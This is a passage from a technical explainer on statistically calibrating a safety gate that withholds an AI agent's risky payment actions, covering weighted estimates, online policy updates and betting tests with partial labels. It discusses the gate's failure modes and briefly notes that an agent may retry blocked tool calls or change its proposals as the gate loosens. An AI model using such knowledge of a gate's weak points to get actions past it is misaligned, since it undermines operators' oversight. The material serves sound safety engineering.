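If the safe gate has a fixed threshold and never executes payments that score above 0.3, its log contains no evidence about them, and the formula gives them a probability of zero for every β. The gate would have to execute a few of these payments at random to provide that evidence. Long runs are also difficult because their weights multiply from step to step. If the new policy is twice as likely to take each logged action, a run of 20 steps gets a weight of over a million (own calculations).

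Prinster and colleagues tested the method on selecting training data and on designing sequences with a small language model, not on agents with tools. In the sequence design task, more than 80% of the proposed sequences became invalid without control. The method kept that share near the chosen limit, and moderate limits slightly improved the best designs by reducing wasted attempts.

### Updating the policy round after round

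The example above has one fixed safe log. In practice, an operator may update the gate every week. Each week's gate then depends on the previous week's results and determines what the next log will contain, so the cases are neither independent nor exchangeable, and the ordinary tests do not apply.

*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) addresses this situation with weights calculated from every order in which the logged cases could have occurred. Suppose the system executed 10% of payments in the first week and will execute 50% in the second, and the two cases are one execution and one review. The order "review, then execution" has probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%, and the reverse order has probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. Given these two cases, the probability that the execution came last is therefore 45 / (45 + 5) = 90%, which is its weight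 for estimating harm in the second week (own example).

The number of possible orders grows too quickly to check them all, so Guo and colleagues approximate the weights with a fast matrix algorithm. They then choose a policy in three steps:

1. Estimate the harm of each candidate policy with these weights, assuming the worst loss for the next case.
2. Use the Gaussian multiplier bootstrap from the section on dependence to find a margin that covers the estimation errors of all the candidates together.
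3. Deploy any candidate whose estimate plus margin is within the limit, or return to a known safe policy if there is none.

Unlike Conformal Policy Control, this method aims to keep the chosen policy's harm within the limit with probability 1 − δ. But the probability approaches that level only as the amount of data grows, so the method gives no guarantee for a log of a particular size. The proof also requires a fixed number of candidates, policies that stabilise over time in a specific mathematical sense, and a minimum probability for every action. The last requirement rules out a gate that always withholds actions scoring above λ.

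In experiments on simulated medical and investment decisions, where new data changed the policy, the method kept harm within the limit at the required rate. A third test used a language model that could decline to answer safety questions, but the sequence of models was fixed in advance. No test covered an agent that retries a blocked tool call.

### Recalibrating on a gated log

Once a gate is running, the operator can observe what happened after an executed payment, but not what a withheld payment would have done. For tasks with one action, a log recorded at λ3 can therefore show the harm at λ1 and λ2, but not at λ4 or λ5.

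On the running log, moving from λ3 to λ5 would execute 57 more actions, 22 of them harmful. If the operator counted missing outcomes as harmless, executed harm at λ5 would appear to be 3.0% instead of 5.2%, and λ5 would wrongly pass a 5% limit. Counting all missing outcomes as harmful would raise the executed harm figure to 8.7% (own calculations).

The operator can fill the gap by labelling some withheld actions, through expert review or by running them in a sandbox. If each withheld action has a known probability q of being labelled, each labelled action counts 1/q times. With q = 25%, the operator would label about 14 of the 57 actions and count each harmful one four times. The estimated harm at λ5 would be right on average, with a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points from the labelling alone (own calculation). Labelling only the actions that look suspicious would not work, because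 their chance of selection would be unknown and many others would have no chance of being selected.

Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, combine this idea with the betting test. Let I = 1 if the operator labels a case and 0 otherwise. The case multiplies the wealth by

1 + b × (α − (I/q) × L),

where L is the loss and b the size of the bet. Since I/q averages 1, the bet stays fair when some labels are missing. The wealth must never become negative, so b can be at most 1/(1/q − α) for the smallest q in use. With q = 25% and α = 5%, the largest bet is about 0.25, compared with 1.05 when every case has a label (own calculation). Fewer labels therefore mean smaller bets and slower certification.

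The gate starts with the strictest threshold and moves to a looser one only when the wealth for that threshold and every stricter one has reached 1/δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold it ever uses is within the harm limit. The proof combines the argument for fixed-sequence testing with Ville's inequality.

A prediction r of each case's loss can reduce the number of labels needed. The factor becomes

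1 + b × (α − r − (I/q) × (L − r)),

so the labels only have to correct the prediction's errors. A poor prediction slows the test but does not invalidate it. Labels are most useful where the outcome is most uncertain. With an accurate prediction, the best labelling probability is proportional to the standard deviation of the loss, so an action with a 50% chance of harm should be labelled about 3.6 times as often as one with a 2% chance (own calculation).

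Xu and colleagues tested this on simulated data and on image classification, with a budget to label 30% of cases. For the same number of labels, using a model's predictions to choose which cases to label brought the setting closer to the best safe one than labelling every case or a random 30%. All the methods kept the rate of safety violations below the permitted 5%.

For an action gate, most executed actions already have an observable outcome, and actions that score above the loosest candidate threshold need no label because they would be withheld under every candidate. The operator can therefore use the labelling budget on withheld actions that score below the loosest threshold. An operator with an abstention limit can add a second betting test that starts from the loosest threshold, splitting δ between the two tests as in the two opposing sequences.

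The method assumes that cases are independent draws from one distribution, that harm never falls as λ grows, and that some setting is always safe. The first two assumptions can fail when the gate changes the agent's behaviour. Each time the gate loosens, the agent sees fewer refusals and may change its later proposals, so data collected under the old threshold may no longer describe its behaviour under the new one. Labelling a withheld payment shows whether that payment would have done harm, but not what the agent would have done next.

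A possible solution is to label the rest of the run instead of one action. The operator would pick withheld actions at random with known probabilities, restore the saved environment, and let the agent continue under the candidate gate. Zhao and colleagues show that a random sample of continuations can replace running all of them. This approach depends on restored runs behaving like live ones.
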